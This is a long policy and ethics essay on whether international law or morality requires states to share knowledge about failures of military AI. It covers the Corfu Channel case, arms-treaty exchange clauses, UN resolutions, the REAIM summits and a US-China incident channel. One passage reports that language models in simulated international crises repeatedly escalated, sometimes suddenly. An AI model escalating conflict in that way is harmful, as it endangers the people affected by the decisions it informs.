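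The precedent is much weaker against a state that sold the drones. The buyer decides where to put them, and the danger arises in the buyer's waters, so the principle about territory applies to the buyer. That leaves mainly considerations of humanity, and the Court listed its principles together without saying whether that one would be enough alone. In 1986 the ICJ held that the United States had broken customary law by failing to disclose the mines it had laid off Nicaragua, so a duty to warn can apply outside a state's own territory. But the United States was responsible for laying those mines, while a seller that learns of a defect after delivery has neither placed the weapon nor given it a place to operate. A court might still require a warning if the seller knew that a particular ferry was about to come within range, but the ICJ has never had to decide such a case.

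Most knowledge about AI risks is even further from the facts of the Corfu Channel case. The finding that image recognizers trained without snow scenes often fail in snow does not concern an imminent danger to any identifiable ship, and neither does a method for testing such recognizers.

The duty also depends on what the state knows. The Court did not require Albania to search its waters for mines, and it said that control over territory does not by itself prove knowledge of what happens there. A ministry that had never tested its drones in fog could therefore answer that it had nothing to report, so the Corfu duty is of limited use without a separate duty to test. A contractor may also have found the fault in its logs without telling the ministry, and international law does not automatically treat a private company's knowledge as the state's.

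Proving what a state knew is difficult when the evidence is secret. Three weeks after the explosions, Britain swept the channel and recovered mines as evidence, and the Court ruled that this violated Albania's sovereignty. When the Court asked Britain for certain naval orders, Britain refused on grounds of secrecy, and the Court drew no conclusion against it. The British claim succeeded because the Court was willing to infer Albania's knowledge from circumstances, such as the position of its lookouts. A claimant in a software case might similarly rely on an update that a state had quietly issued for its own drones the month before.

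Even a successful claim may bring little. Albania and Britain did not settle the compensation until the 1990s. The claim also belonged to Britain, not to the sailors' families. A farm worker injured by a drone in Syria would likewise need a government willing to take up his case and a court with jurisdiction over the other side.

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN expert body, drafted rules for hazardous activities that may cause physical harm across a border. A state responsible for such an activity would notify its neighbours of the risk and exchange the available information with them. The rules might cover trials of armed drones near a border. But states have not turned the draft into a treaty, and it allows them to withhold data vital to national security, a category in which many militaries would include any test result.

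### The duty to ensure respect for the law of war

All states are parties to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, and in common Article 1 they undertake "to respect and to ensure respect for" the Conventions. The ICRC bases weapons reviews on these words. It also reads them to mean that a party must not encourage or assist violations by other states, and must do what it reasonably can to prevent them. What it can reasonably do depends on its influence, so a close ally or arms supplier has to do more than a distant country.

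The United States disputes the second obligation. In 2016 the State Department's legal adviser rejected the view that common Article 1 requires states to prevent violations by others in conflicts they are not part of, although he said the United States often tries to do so as a matter of policy. The ICJ has leaned toward the ICRC's view. In 2024, in Nicaragua's case against Germany over arms for Israel, the Court reminded all states of their obligations when they transfer weapons to a party to a conflict, but it did not specify what a supplier must tell the recipient.

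Suppose a supplier knows that its recognition system confuses ambulances with troop carriers at dusk, but keeps delivering it to an army at war without disclosing the fault. This is clearly wrong morally, but common Article 1 concerns violations of the law, and an honest mistake is not always a violation. If the buyer did not know about the fault and took the precautions that seemed feasible, a strike on an ambulance might be a lawful accident. If the supplier had warned the buyer, the same strike at dusk without a second check would probably be unlawful. Read literally, Article 1 would therefore let a supplier keep its customer's conduct lawful by staying silent, which fits poorly with the duty to ensure respect for the law. A better reading is that a supplier must pass on what the buyer needs to know to take precautions. This reading is plausible, especially for allies who choose targets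 together, but no court has confirmed it.

Such a duty would also be narrow. The supplier could fulfil it by sending a confidential message to the army that uses the system, and would not have to tell rivals or the public.

### The right to science

Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights gives the public a better claim, at least on paper. The parties to this 1966 treaty recognize everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications. The article's paragraph on cooperation between states is weaker. The parties only "recognize the benefits" of international scientific contacts, which a party could do while still refusing a particular exchange.

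The committee of experts that monitors the Covenant went further in General Comment 25, published in 2020. It interpreted the right to take part in science as including access to information about the risks of particular technologies and a say in controlling them. It also asked states to cooperate in spreading the benefits of artificial intelligence and reducing its risks. A researcher who wants a defence ministry to release a summary of its trials could cite the comment.

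The argument is less convincing for armies than for people, because the right belongs to individuals and knowing how to test a targeting system is not an obvious example of enjoying the benefits of science. This general comment, like the one on the right to life, is not binding. The United States signed the Covenant in 1977 but never ratified it, so the country with perhaps the most experience of military AI is not bound by this obligation.

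### Arms treaties that require exchange

Some arms treaties explicitly require states to exchange technical knowledge. Negotiators included these clauses partly so that states that gave up a weapon would receive help in return, with peaceful uses of the same science or with protection against the weapon. The main examples are the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and Amended Protocol II of 1996, which restricts landmines and booby traps.

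| Clause | What the parties undertake to exchange | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article X | Equipment, materials and information for the peaceful use of biological agents | Decades of dispute over export controls; a working group to develop a mechanism for cooperation only in 2022 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article XI | Chemicals, equipment and information for permitted uses of chemistry | Regular courses, fellowships and laboratory support, alongside the same dispute over export controls |
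| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article X | Equipment and information for protection against chemical weapons | Training and exercises; many parties skip the yearly report on their protective programmes |
| Amended Protocol II, Article 11 | Equipment and information for mine clearance | Practical help in many mined countries; patchy national reporting |

Under all four clauses, which are worded almost identically, the parties "undertake to facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" and have a right to take part in it. This duty is binding but sets no minimum for what must be shared. A state that receives nothing cannot point to a particular document it was owed, so the parties have argued for decades about what counts as compliance.

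In the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee for disarmament, states were still arguing in November 2025 about whether they must share technology. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, France said on behalf of itself, Britain and the United States that the biological and chemical weapons conventions give no state a right to obtain sensitive technologies or materials from others. It said the same of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has a similar clause on sharing technology. Iran replied for the opposite camp that exclusive export control groups restrict developing countries' access to technology and hold back their development. It wanted all states to negotiate common guidelines for transfers instead.

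The three Western states are right that "facilitate" does not mean "supply on request". The clauses still impose a duty under that reading, because a party that blocked all exchange without a reason would hardly be facilitating it. The disagreement is mostly about equipment and materials with an obvious use in weapons. Sharing a warning about a laboratory accident, or instructions for fitting a gas mask, would be much less contentious.

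The chemical weapons convention probably has a better record because it has more staff and money. Its organization in The Hague employs hundreds of people and runs training every year, while the biological convention has a support unit with a handful of staff. The chemical convention also has inspectors and a large industry with an interest in clear rules, which could also explain the difference. Still, the comparison suggests that a clause on exchange achieves little if nobody has the job of organizing the exchange.

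The mines protocol is the closest model for military AI. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are all parties, so states that resist new rules on AI have already accepted a duty to share military safety knowledge. Mine clearance is also useful for attack, because an army that can clear a minefield quickly can advance through it. The negotiators therefore limited one obligation to humanitarian purposes. Under it, parties may not place undue restrictions on mine-clearance equipment and related information meant for those purposes.

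Article 9 of the protocol goes further and requires disclosure to an enemy. After active hostilities end, each side must give the other its records of the mines it laid in areas it no longer controls, though it may withhold them for security reasons while troops remain on the other side's territory. These records are specific, concern a continuing danger to civilians, and have by then lost much of their military value. The same would be true of records of autonomous munitions left behind after a war.

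None of these clauses applies to military AI as such. A treaty binds its parties only on the subject they agreed to, so states that ratified a protocol on mines did not, by doing so, accept a duty to exchange failure rates for recognition software.

### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

In 2023 the American government put forward a set of principles under the title Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. It is not legally binding, and most of its measures are phrased as things states "should" do, such as testing their military AI rigorously throughout its life and training personnel to understand its limits. States should also develop these systems with methods, data and documentation that are "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel",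 which leaves out other states' personnel and the public. The endorsing states say that they will continue to discuss responsible use among themselves and engage with others. The declaration thus supports a commitment to find out how systems fail much more clearly than a commitment to share the findings.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) go a little further on sharing. At the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, backed a call to action that invited states to build knowledge through research, training and capacity building. The blueprint from the 2024 summit in Seoul is stronger because the endorsing states commit to cooperating more closely on capacity building to narrow the knowledge gap. About 60 states endorsed it, but China did not.

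Support fell at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the outcome document, and that the United States and China did not. The signatories encouraged one another to share information about their national oversight arrangements where national security allows, and each government decides for itself when it does. A partner would learn from this information which office approves a system, and perhaps how, but not how often the system fails.

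### What the General Assembly has asked for

Far more states have backed the UN General Assembly's resolutions on AI in the military domain. The first was Resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), which the Netherlands and South Korea proposed. In paragraph 6 the Assembly "calls upon States" to cooperate "on a voluntary basis" in assisting developing countries and sharing knowledge with them. The call is addressed to all states, but only developing countries are meant to receive the knowledge, which consists of good practices and lessons learned about responsible use. The paragraph does not mention test results or data. In the preamble the Assembly recognizes the importance of knowledge exchange among all states but does not request it.

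The Assembly was no firmer about producing knowledge. It "encourages" states to continue assessing the implications of military AI. It also encourages the UN secretariat to facilitate knowledge-sharing, funded only by voluntary contributions.

The resolution passed in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. The United States voted for it, and Russia and North Korea voted against. The resolution also asked the Secretary-General for a report. That report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, appeared in June 2025 and included replies from 31 governments, but none from the United States. The priorities these governments suggested for future talks included capacity building through knowledge-sharing and technology transfer. Some states wanted a binding framework, and others saw no need for new law. The Secretary-General recommended steps toward a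 dedicated UN process on military AI.

In Resolution 80/58, adopted in December 2025, the Assembly instead set up only a single three-day meeting for an informal exchange of views. The vote was 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. Israel, Burundi and the United States now joined Russia and North Korea in opposing it, while Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained.

The American delegation did not give sharing as a reason for its change of position. It warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralised control" over AI and American forces (Bjertén and Varella, 2025, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). It also rejected any role for human rights law in this field and said it welcomed contact outside the UN with other nations. The Netherlands had described the informal meeting, a three-day discussion open to everyone, as the main new element of the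 text. Such a meeting is far from centralized control, so the reversal probably owes more to the change of government in Washington than to the resolution. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) connects the reversal with President Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI.

Russia had opposed the resolution from the start, and its objections were more detailed. It told the committee that the text promoted an exclusively Western approach, based on a concept of "responsible use" unknown to the law of war. It considered the risks exaggerated, because AI in weapons can also reduce errors. It opposed the role given to companies, academics and campaign groups, and thought an existing UN body could hold the same discussion at no extra cost.

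The committee voted separately on many paragraphs. It kept paragraph 8, on sharing knowledge with developing countries, by 147 votes to 3, with 4 abstentions. Russia and Iran had announced that they would vote against it. Iran insisted in the same speech that a few countries must not monopolize new technologies, but it objected to the paragraph's reference to "responsible" AI, a term it considered ambiguous and a possible excuse for restrictions. Mexico voted for the resolution but had a related worry, that countries already using military AI were defining responsibility before everyone else had discussed it. Some of the intended recipients of the knowledge suspect that it will come with conditions.

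### The Geneva talks of 2026

The informal meeting took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs was responsible for organizing it and writing a factual summary for the First Committee. Scientists, companies and campaign groups could take part alongside governments. The United States stayed away, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026).

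Participants heard experts describe systems such as Maven, and many of them warned that faster decisions leave less time for human judgement. Participants discussed responses ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary measures such as exchanges of information, but reached no consensus on any of them. Russia firmly opposed all binding measures, but most participants agreed that further consultations would be useful. South Korea's ambassador suggested that states use the following months to consider what the General Assembly should do in the autumn.

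Autonomous weapons have their own, older process at the UN. The annual resolution on them again had broad support in autumn 2026, with 163 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The harder decision came in November in Geneva, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that includes the mines protocol described above. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

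A clear majority of states wanted to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the drafts weakened during the last night. At about 2 a.m., the text still provided that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

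A group of government experts has 2027 and 2028 to work on the text. States will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Both assessments are defensible, because the experts have a drafting task but Russia and the United States can still prevent a binding result.

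The instrument's drafters have not settled what it will include on sharing knowledge. They could copy Article 11 of the mines protocol almost word for word and apply it to methods for testing autonomous weapons. States that reject limits on the weapons themselves might accept such a clause, since the original already binds most of them. The clause would not cover decision-support systems like Maven, because the talks concern only autonomous weapons.

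### What the law requires now

International law does not contain a general duty to share knowledge about the risks of military AI. No treaty imposes one. A customary rule would require a general practice of sharing and a belief among states that it is legally required, but states usually keep test results secret.

The 167 states that voted for Resolution 80/58 confirmed that they do not consider themselves obliged to share what they know, because the text calls for sharing "on a voluntary basis". Supporters of a duty might still cite the vote, since the ICJ accepted in 1996 that General Assembly resolutions can be evidence of an emerging customary rule. But that depends on a resolution's content and the circumstances of its adoption, and a larger majority for voluntary sharing only makes it clearer that states see no obligation. A future resolution with different wording could begin to change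 the position, but it would need support from the states that hold most of the knowledge, including some that now vote no.

States do have several narrower duties. A state that knows of a grave and imminent danger to foreign ships in its waters must warn them, and this should also apply when faulty software causes the danger. A state that supplies or fights alongside an army has a good, though contested, legal reason to tell it about faults likely to cause unlawful attacks. The parties to the arms treaties must facilitate exchanges on chemical protection and mine clearance, whether or not the equipment uses AI. Separate agreements require states to report certain nuclear accidents, but the UN's norms on reporting software vulnerabilities are voluntary.

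These duties mostly concern warnings and seldom cover the test methods, trial data or training that would let another state find faults itself. The duty to produce such knowledge has a firmer legal basis in Article 36, but a state may keep the results secret. A government that wants a legal right to the failure rate of a system it is buying should therefore put that right in the contract.

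## The moral case for sharing and the case against

Because international law leaves most sharing to each state's discretion, anyone who wants a wider duty has to argue for it on moral grounds. There are four such arguments, based on imposed risk, rescue, the common good and prudence. Which states have a duty, and to whom, depends on the argument, so a government could accept one and still refuse a request based on another.

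### Imposed risk

A state that fields a targeting system exposes other people to its errors. The article on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others, meaning a right that holds unless something outweighs it. An absolute right would be unworkable, because everyone who drives through a town slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian dies, and nobody could drive if each resident had a veto. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes fair exchange as the rule for when one person may endanger another. I may endanger you by driving because you may endanger me in the same way, and we both gain from a society with cars.

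Military AI often fails this test. The farm workers in Barisha bore the risk of an American targeting error and imposed no comparable risk on anyone in the United States. Syrians may have gained from the death of the Islamic State's leader, but that does not show that the danger to the workers was as low as it could have been.

An example from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), by the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, helps explain why imposing a risk creates a duty to share information. Officials must remove hazardous waste from a site near people's homes, so they fence off the site and warn the residents. Someone may still get hurt, but the officials have given the residents a valuable chance to stay away. *Scanlon on substantive responsibility* (Voorhoeve 2007) examines this account and the common judgement behind it, that harm people cannot avoid by choosing well deserves more of our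 effort than harm they can. People cannot choose to avoid a danger they do not know about, so a state that imposes a risk owes the people it endangers whatever information would help them avoid it.

Information about the risks of military AI helps only those who can act on it. A captain who hears that sea drones are unreliable in fog can wait for clear weather. But a farmer who hears that a drone may mistake his tractor for an army truck still has to bring in the harvest, and the warning does not make it his fault if the drone attacks him. So the state has to reduce the danger to him itself, or inform someone else who can, such as an ally flying the same drone.

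A warning may also come too late or never arrive. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) asks what we owe people who suffer severe harm from risky but highly beneficial activities through no fault of their own. He uses Scanlon's contractualism, which judges conduct by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. He thinks a version of the theory that considers only each person's prospects beforehand cannot properly explain what we owe the victims. Before the raid, any one farm worker near Barisha had a tiny chance of being hit, but the survivor lost an arm. Endörfer writes about compensation, but if actual losses matter, it seems natural to add that the survivor should at least learn what happened to him.

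Under this argument, states that field or supply military AI owe information to the people they endanger, at home or abroad. They owe more when the risk is greater and when those people receive less of the benefit. A state that does neither imposes no such risk, so the argument creates no duty for it, however much its scientists know.

### Rescue

Peter Singer's 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" is the classic source for a duty that does not depend on having caused the danger. In Singer's example, a man who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in to save the child, although it will muddy his clothes. Singer's general principle is that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it. He sees no moral difference between a child in the pond and one on another continent.

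The principle applies to military AI if a state knows of a fault likely to kill people, telling others would prevent some of the deaths, and doing so would require little sacrifice. These conditions plausibly hold for the general warning about image recognizers in snow. They would hold just as plausibly if a civilian laboratory in a country with no military AI had made the discovery, so the duty extends to such countries too.

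But a warning saves lives only if a foreign ministry of defence reads it, believes it and changes its procedures, whereas the man at the pond can pull the child out himself. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, information about an algorithm's testing hardly changed how people used its advice. A warning that takes little work can still be worth sending. A day of an official's time is well spent on one that has a 1% chance of saving a life.

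The harder issue is how much a state must give up. Under the principle stated above, it may refuse to disclose information if doing so would sacrifice anything morally significant, and one soldier's life certainly is. Singer preferred a stronger version, which excuses us only if we would have to sacrifice something of comparable importance. A state would then have to disclose information that would save 50 foreign civilians, even if two of its own soldiers would die as a result. Hardly any government would accept this, but the case for sharing general warnings does not depend on the stronger version.

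The argument from rescue thus implies that any state with the knowledge has a duty to share it with anyone in danger, unless doing so would require a serious sacrifice. It gives weaker support for a duty to find out more, because a passer-by who must save a drowning child need not go looking for other children in danger.

### Knowledge of dangers as a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded from it. Knowledge about risks has the first property, since a hundred ministries can use the same warning. It has the second only once it is published, since a state can keep it classified until then. Markets and governments tend to undersupply such goods. Suppose that a study of why recognizers confuse civilian and military vehicles would cost $10 million and be worth $1 million to each of 30 states. No state would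 pay for it alone, although together they would gain $20 million after costs. If we also accept the moral premise that those who benefit from a joint effort should each bear a fair share of it, states ought to produce and share this knowledge together.

Denise Garcia, a political scientist and a member of GC REAIM, has developed this approach for military AI under the name "common good governance". According to Global Policy's *Book Review* of her book *The AI Military Race*, she aims for global public goods that ensure "the mutual benefit and common good of all peoples". Her conditions for such cooperation include authoritative knowledge, communities of experts and rules for taking precautions before the danger is certain. In *A global framework to govern military AI*, Garcia (2023) draws lessons from the repair of the ozone layer, ocean law and cooperation in Antarctica and outer space.

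Cooperation to protect the ozone layer is an encouraging precedent, but a country that released ozone-destroying chemicals damaged its own protection from the sun as well as everyone else's. A targeting system's errors, by contrast, mostly harm people in other countries, and the system's owner may gain by hiding those errors. In addition, Garcia's central proposal is a treaty banning autonomous weapons rather than an exchange of test results.

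The Catholic Church has a similar tradition. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on artificial intelligence, Leo XIV (2026) repeats the Church's teaching that the goods of the earth are meant for everyone and that private property is subordinate to this purpose. He extends this teaching to patents, algorithms and data, and objects when a few hold them without adequate sharing. He also calls for universal access to technologies and to "the education needed to use them" (quoted in Catholic Herald, 2026), which would support training as well as publication.

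Read literally, the principle is too broad, because it would cover targeting algorithms. Leo clearly does not want every army to have them, since the same letter calls for the most rigorous ethical constraints on AI in war. His plea that shared knowledge become "a true common good rather than an instrument of dominance" concerns health data. The Holy See (2026) welcomed the risk assessments of a new UN scientific panel, but it was referring to AI in general. Applying these ideas to armies' failure reports therefore extends them, but it is reasonable because a warning about a danger can be useful to everyone without helping anyone build a weapon.

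On this argument, every state should contribute according to its means, whether or not it fields military AI, and every state may use the resulting knowledge. For example, a large power could contribute trial results, and a small northern country could provide a winter test range.

### A rival's accident

The argument from prudence applies even to a government that cares only about its own citizens. A rival's system may fail in a way that looks like an attack or provokes one, and the war that follows would kill those citizens too. If sharing knowledge makes this less likely, the government has a reason to share.

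The danger has a precedent, though not one involving machine learning. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and Americans were safer because the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Several governments raised a similar worry about AI in their submissions for the UN Secretary-General's 2025 report, which lists technical failure among the possible causes of unintended escalation. Garcia (2025), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, adds that secrecy increases the danger, because states assume the worst when they cannot see what their rivals are building. She recommends lasting institutions in which states can share lessons from high-stakes military uses of AI.

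Rivals can cooperate on the risks of military AI because one side's loss in war is not always the other's gain. Fujimoto and Benz trace this idea to Cold War thinking on arms control. They suspect it may be too early for agreed limits on military AI, but see a use for confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness.

A state that discovers that its own AI adviser tends to escalate crises has probably learned something about its rival's adviser too. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment that suggests this. Rivera and colleagues (2024) put five language models into simulated international crises, and all five escalated, sometimes suddenly. A later study of 12 newer models had similar results.

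In their foreword to GC REAIM's report, two Dutch ministers refer to a "shared interest" in AI systems that remain reliable, but rivals share that interest only for some systems. A state benefits if its rival's early-warning software raises fewer false alarms, but not if the rival's missiles hit their targets more often.

A state could have reason to share what it knows simply to protect its own citizens. If a disclosure cut the yearly chance of an accidental war from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, and the war would kill 10 million of the state's citizens, the disclosure would save an average of 1,000 of them a year. That would justify giving the rival some military advantage. However, nobody can measure such probabilities, and a government that distrusts its rival can easily pick numbers that justify silence.

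A government that shares knowledge about the risks of military AI with a rival does so for the sake of its own citizens, so the rival has no claim to that knowledge. The same reasoning applies to a country without military AI if it has something useful to share and a war between others would affect it.

### Duties to one's own soldiers and citizens

A defence minister might answer that she owes more to her own soldiers than to strangers, and that revealing a weakness could get them killed. She does owe them more, just as a father may rescue his own drowning child before someone else's. But he may not push another child into the pond to save his own. Likewise, a state's special duties to its own people limit what it must do to rescue others, but they are a much weaker excuse when its own weapon causes the danger.

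A state's duties to its own soldiers do not make foreigners' lives worthless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1950 report by the American research institute RAND, which recommended an air strategy that would have killed an unacceptable number of aircrew. The report left the crews' deaths out of its calculations, in effect valuing their lives at zero. A government that considers only its own soldiers when deciding whether to disclose a fault gives everyone else's lives no value. It could give foreign civilians half the weight it gives its soldiers and still conclude that it should send many warnings, because a general warning rarely puts a soldier at risk. Some disclosures protect soldiers directly, such as telling an ally's pilots that an air-defence system may mistake them for the enemy.

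### Help for an unjust army

Knowledge that prevents errors can also help an army that kills civilians deliberately. Better recognition would only help such an army find its victims. Leo XIV warns that people can quickly turn technology made for defence to offensive use. A state that supplied the knowledge would share responsibility for the result.

The usual reply is that the army would fight anyway, and would kill more bystanders with a system that makes more mistakes. This is fair if the army is careless but pursues lawful aims, but not if it intends to kill the people it is killing. The objection is therefore a good reason not to give such an army test methods or training. It does not justify hiding a danger from potential victims, though the army will also read anything published. The sharer should look for information that is more useful to people avoiding the weapon than to those operating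 it, such as how long a crashed munition remains dangerous.

### Weapons that ought to be banned

Many people believe that autonomous weapons should not exist. The Holy See (2025) asked the UN Security Council for an immediate moratorium on lethal ones. *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC warned in August 2026 that the world was dangerously close to crossing "a moral red line" by letting machines target humans. Someone who agrees may fear that governments will make these weapons seem more acceptable by exchanging advice on using them safely. The officials who run the exchange might also gain an interest in keeping the weapons legal.

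A state can limit the harm a weapon does without approving of it. Governments that have renounced anti-personnel mines still teach others to clear them. Leo XIV rules out entrusting lethal decisions to machines, but he also insists that people be able to reconstruct how any system used in war reached its decisions. He thinks it worthwhile to instil sound judgement in AI systems as far as possible. Reports of failures would also help the campaign for a ban, since campaigners now depend largely on leaks and journalists. Because the November 2026 conference did not agree to negotiate prohibitions, people will have to live with these weapons for some years.

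The objection that sharing knowledge makes autonomous weapons more acceptable is stronger against a joint certificate of safety. If ten governments declared such a weapon safe, they would make it more acceptable than if they published a list of its failures. The related claim that safer weapons invite riskier use is about how armies behave, and does not depend on what governments appear to approve. Neither objection is a reason to withhold information about faults in decision-support systems, which most proposals for a ban would leave legal.

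### Free riders

Suppose three states each run 1,000 comparable trials of the same recognizer without a failure, but only two publish their results. Those two can pool their 2,000 trials and claim a failure rate below 1.5 in 1,000. The third can combine all 3,000 trials and claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, so it has the best evidence despite sharing none of its own.

The third state's free riding is unfair, but the two open states have halved the bound of 3 in 1,000 that each could have claimed alone, and the third state's use of their results takes nothing away from them. Free riding does more damage to future research, because if every state expects others to run the trials, none may run them. States can discourage this by publishing general findings and reserving raw data for contributors. They would then have to set each state's contribution according to its means, or the rule would exclude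 poor states along with selfish ones.

### Five recipients

The table shows what each argument supports for five recipients.

| Recipient | Imposed risk | Rescue | Common good | Prudence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ally | Warnings about systems that endanger its people | Nearly everything useful, because confidential sharing costs little | Joint trials and pooled data | Much the same, because one partner's errors can kill the other's troops |
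| A rival in peacetime | Warnings to people near the sharer's own systems | General findings | General findings and joint research | Whatever makes an accidental war less likely |
| An enemy at war | Warnings to civilians, but not to soldiers | What does not cost the sharer's soldiers their lives | Published findings only | Whatever prevents further escalation |
| A repressive government | Warnings to its people, if the sharer's systems endanger them | Warnings to those in danger, but no help for the security forces | Knowledge for its public | Depends on its weapons, not on how it treats its people |
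| A buyer of the sharer's system | Failure rates, safe conditions of use and notice of defects | The same, because often only the seller knows | Nothing beyond what all states receive | Whatever protects the seller's reputation and its own users |

All four arguments favour sharing with an ally, unless the ally is fighting an unjust war, but they lead to different conclusions about sharing with a rival in peacetime. A state that teaches its rival to catch false alarms in the rival's own radar does so for reasons of prudence or rescue, because it did not impose the risk that the faulty radar creates. A rival could therefore demand a warning about the sharing state's drones as something owed, but could only ask for help with its own radar.

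In wartime, soldiers who are fighting have no claim to learn how to escape the weapons aimed at them. The civilians around them do have that claim, but a state cannot always warn civilians without also informing the soldiers. If it told a town that its drones misread vehicles painted in a certain pattern, the enemy would soon paint its tanks that way. The state could instead stop using the drones near the town, which would protect the civilians without telling the enemy why.

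The arguments for and against sharing conflict most sharply when the recipient is a repressive government with nuclear weapons. It is prudent to tell such a government how missile-warning software can mistake a satellite launch for an attack, but concern for its people rules out helping it recognize protesters' faces. A state can usually share the first kind of knowledge and withhold the second. The arguments do conflict, however, over a general method for testing image recognizers, which might serve both purposes. Preventing a nuclear war would outweigh almost anything, but the state should have a definite reason to think that sharing the method would make one less likely, because a remote possibility would not justify helping the police.

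The buyer of a military AI system has the strongest claim to shared knowledge based on imposed risk. The seller helped to create the danger, was probably paid for the system, and may be the only one who knows about a fault in it. The claim holds even if the buyer is careless or unfriendly, because the people near its weapons did not choose the supplier. If the buyer is deliberately attacking civilians, the seller should stop supporting the system instead of improving it.

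### When others do not reciprocate

Whether a prudent state should share with a rival that shares nothing depends on three quantities. Let *c* be what the state loses by sharing, *s* what it gains because the rival's systems become less likely to start a war, and *r* what it would gain if the rival shared in return.

If *s* is greater than *c*, the state should share whatever the rival does. A general warning usually falls in this range because the state loses almost nothing by sharing it. If *c* is greater than *s* but less than *s* + *r*, both states gain from an exchange, but each would do better by receiving without giving. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it probably applies to much detailed test data. The states can still cooperate by exchanging a little at a time, so that either can stop as soon as the other does. If *c* exceeds *s* + *r*, the state has no prudential reason to share,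 even with a rival that reciprocates.

The argument from the common good depends most on reciprocity. A fair share is a share of a joint effort, so a state that is alone in contributing may reasonably stop. But a country that does not contribute because it cannot afford trials has not violated reciprocity, unlike one that refuses to contribute.

Reciprocity matters much less to the other two arguments. A drowning child has nothing to offer in return, and a villager is not to blame if his government hides its own test results. Hansson's idea of fair exchange concerns an exchange of risks, so people who impose no risk in return have a stronger claim to a warning.

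Even if other states did not share in return, a state would still owe warnings of grave danger to the people its systems threaten, notice of defects to its buyers, and an explanation to those it has harmed. It should also publish general findings when doing so places almost no burden on it. It could withhold raw data, joint trials and training from states that could contribute but refuse. It would still have to test its own systems, because a rival's refusal to share does not make them any safer.

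## Warnings and incident reports between states

A warning is usually less of a burden on a state than any other form of sharing, and hostile governments have exchanged warnings about dangerous weapons for more than fifty years. Diplomats call these warnings notifications. In a notification, one state tells another that a dangerous event has happened or may happen. It goes to a particular recipient, who may have to act on it at once.

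Leaders can use a hotline in any crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the best-known one, a teleprinter link, in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline can carry a notification but does not oblige anyone to send one. Transparency reports come out on a schedule, for example once a year, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on press reports, help researchers find patterns afterwards, but they cannot help an air-defence officer who has a few minutes to work out why a foreign drone is approaching.

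### The US–Chinese channel for AI incidents

The United States and China agreed in 2026 to create a channel for such notifications. In May, during President Trump's visit to Beijing, the two governments decided to hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Their last official talks on the subject had taken place in May 2024, a gap that Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, finds remarkable (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). The new talks began in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, China's commerce ministry announced (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). A few days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and set up the channel.

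Each government published its own account. Item 7 of *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, provides for a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange "in November 2026", and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the American sentences next to the Chinese ones. They are almost identical, but the American version sets the next exchange for "by November 2026" and refers to "SI incidents", because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence". The White House said both sides had agreed to use that term (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but the Chinese text still uses "AI".

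Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear how serious an incident must be to warrant using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, later said that either government should be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

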